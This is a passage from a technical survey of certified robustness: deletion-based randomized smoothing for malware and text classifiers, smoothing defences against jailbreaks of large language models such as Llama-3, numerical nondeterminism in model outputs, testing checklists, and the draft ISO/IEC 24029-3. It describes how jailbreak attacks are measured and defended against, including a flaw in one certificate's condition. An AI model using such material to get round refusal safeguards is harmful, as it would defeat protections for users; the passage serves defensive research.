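apart from exact ties. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the program itself only deletes. Their proof compares the two inputs through their longest common subsequence.

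With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.99$, the radius is 6 edits, which is the maximum at this deletion rate even for a classifier that is right on every shortened copy. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$, the method certifies no edits, because $\mu$ is estimated from a sample and so stays below 1.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network that detects malicious programs from their bytes. The second column follows from the formula, and the others show their results:

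| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median radius is at or just below the maximum in every row, so the deletion rate almost completely determines the certificate for a typical file. A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in this dataset. Four of six published attacks produced files well outside the certified distance. Smoothing still lowered the success rate of several attacks, but the certificate does not explain the reduction.

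A file of several hundred thousand bytes still has thousands left after 99% are deleted, but deleting 90% of a 20-word sentence leaves only two words. Few sentences can be classified from two words.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each operation: random synonyms for substitution, random permutations for reordering, normally distributed noise on the embeddings for insertion, and setting embeddings to zero for deletion. With LSTM and BERT classifiers on three datasets, the average certified accuracy was 81.7%. The radii are not comparable with those of RS-Del because some measure distance between embeddings rather than the number of edits. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaptDel* that certificates of this kind typically do not cover any fixed number of edits.

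AdaptDel improves on RS-Del by deleting more from longer texts. Above a minimum deletion rate, it keeps about the same number of words whatever the length. If that number is 20, it deletes 80% of a 100-word text and 98% of a 1,000-word text. Increasing the rate from 80% to 98% raises the largest possible radius for substitutions from 3 to 34. Insertions and deletions change the length and therefore the deletion rate, so AdaptDel needs a more complicated proof than RS-Del.

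On four text classification tasks with RoBERTa, AdaptDel and its tuned version increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, with at most two percentage points less accuracy than earlier smoothing methods. According to the abstract, the median certificate covers up to $10^{30}$ times as many texts. In a 300-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

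### Smoothing for large language models

Majority voting requires a small set of labels, so it does not work well on long answers, which are rarely identical. Most methods for large language models therefore certify a decision, such as whether the model refuses a request, rather than the wording of its answer.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply smoothing to Llama-3. Deleting tokens would shift the position codes, so they leave every token in place and block attention to randomly chosen user tokens, but never to the operator's instructions. They also train the model on partly hidden prompts. In their tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

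The printed condition for their certificate is too weak. If the program keeps $k$ of $N$ user tokens, let $P_0$ be the probability that none of $R$ changed tokens is among them. Cheng and colleagues certify $R$ changes if

$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the shares of votes for the two decisions. Take a prompt of ten tokens, of which the program keeps five. One changed token is hidden in half of the copies, so $P_0 = 0.5$ and the right-hand side is zero. If 90% of the copies of the original prompt lead to a refusal, the condition is met. But an attacker's token might reverse the decision in every copy where it is visible, which would leave as few as 40% of the copies refusing. The majority would then comply with the request.

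The argument used for deletion gives $p_A - p_B > 2 - 2P_0$ instead, which no result can satisfy when $P_0 = 0.5$. This error does not affect the measured attack success rates, but any certified radii calculated with the printed condition need recalculating. Cheng and colleagues also call the certificate deterministic, although it depends on a random sample and allows a probability of error, typically 0.1%.

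Their distance compares the prompts position by position. An attack that appends a suffix changes the length, so a proof for substitutions needs further steps to cover it. *CertMoE* (2026) extends smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models and also counts only differences at the same position. AdaptDel covers insertions, but its experiments only include classifiers much smaller than current language models.

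Blocking attention hides tokens only from attention layers. A recurrent layer in a hybrid model would still process those tokens and update its state with them, so the program has to remove or replace them before they reach any layer.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that attack success declines gradually, and assumes instead that the attack then fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The new guarantee is more realistic for the attacks that supplied the data, but a new attack may be less sensitive to changed characters. Deletion smoothing requires no assumption about how an attack works.

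### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Statistical tests are harder to repeat than they look, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always chooses the highest-scoring token. This can happen because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1.

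Serving software processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size may change how it splits the long sums inside the model. Other users' requests can therefore slightly alter the scores for an unchanged prompt. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring numbers near 12 are 0.0625 apart, so a difference in rounding can reverse the order of two candidate tokens with nearly equal scores.

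Once one token differs between runs, the model continues from a different text. If each token has a 0.05% chance of introducing a difference, 22% of 500-token answers and 92% of 5,000-token answers will differ somewhere. Fixing the sampling seed does not prevent this, because the seed determines only the random numbers, and the token probabilities they are compared with still vary slightly.

Rounding differences in a recurrent model's state can also grow before any output changes. In the earlier one-number model with $a = 1.05$, a difference of $10^{-7}$ grows past $10^{-4}$ after 142 steps.

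The same problem affects the counterexamples that verification tools report. In VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues added to the tolerance rules described earlier by fixing the versions of the ONNX software that checked each submitted input and running it on the processor of the machine type the competing team had chosen. This makes borderline verdicts repeatable. A fixed output tolerance is harder to justify for a long recurrent computation than for a short feedforward one, because rounding differences can grow over more steps.

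A tester should fix or record at least the following:

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Zeros, random values or a saved state | The same input gives a different output |
| Resets | Which events clear the state and the cache | One test case affects the next |
| Cache reuse | Whether the software reuses keys and values from earlier requests | The stored values may come from a different batch or number format |
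| Chunking | The length and boundaries of the pieces in which the software reads the input | Sums run in a different order, or the state does not carry over |
| Precision | Number formats of the weights, state, cache and intermediate sums | Small contributions disappear |
| Batch setting | Batch size and whether other requests share the batch | Near-ties between tokens change |
| Sampling | Seed, temperature and any limit on candidate tokens | The model draws different tokens |
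| Software and hardware | Versions and processor type | The order of operations changes |

A tester trying to reproduce one particular failure should hold all settings constant, including batch size, but should vary the batch size as it varies in the live service when estimating the failure rate in use. With a fixed batch size, a prompt that fails in 2% of live batches might fail in every test run or in none.

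Answers to the same prompt are correlated, as are the steps of one sequence, so running 500 prompts ten times does not give 5,000 independent trials. Before comparing two versions of a model, the tester should run the old version twice to measure how much its answers change between runs. In the earlier experiment with cache faults, changing the batches alone altered 11% of the programming answers. If a new version altered 14%, numerical variation could account for most of those changes.

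### The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a planned companion, on statistical methods, to the international standard on formal methods. ISO (2025) dates the draft 8 December 2025, and the identical British draft, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), followed on 2 February 2026. The public enquiry closed on 28 April 2026, according to the *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* page of Serbia's standards body, ISS. The document was still a draft then, and its requirements could change before publication.

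The draft covers a system from its first specification to its retirement. Developers must describe the intended domain and the expected disturbances, and set thresholds before they run the assessment. They must test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. After deployment, they must regularly collect representative data and check it against the same thresholds. If deployment changes the number format or reorders calculations, they should check statistically that the system still meets its thresholds.

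One group of methods compares performance under normal and unusual conditions. Another applies a known disturbance and counts failures. A third estimates the probability of a violation, with techniques designed to find rare failures. ISO recommends using measures based on the curvature of the output space only to compare models, rather than to draw absolute conclusions.

A system passes a targeted test, and counts as robust, if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. This rule is weak because it requires neither a confidence bound nor a minimum number of trials. With a threshold of 1%, a system whose true failure rate is 5% would pass a test of ten cases about 60% of the time. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 independent cases without a failure.

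The draft also treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Low entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on few outputs, which it can do without becoming more accurate, as in the earlier cache test with zeroed keys.

For sequences, ISO distinguishes tests on independent inputs from tests of whether an agent's successive actions can lead to a forbidden state. It recommends statistical methods for the second kind of test only if the output space is small enough and the tester runs enough sequences, because sampling can miss rare paths. A controller with five possible actions has about ten million sequences of ten steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ sequences of the same length, so testers have to group its free-text outputs into a few outcomes, such as "refund approved" and "refund refused".
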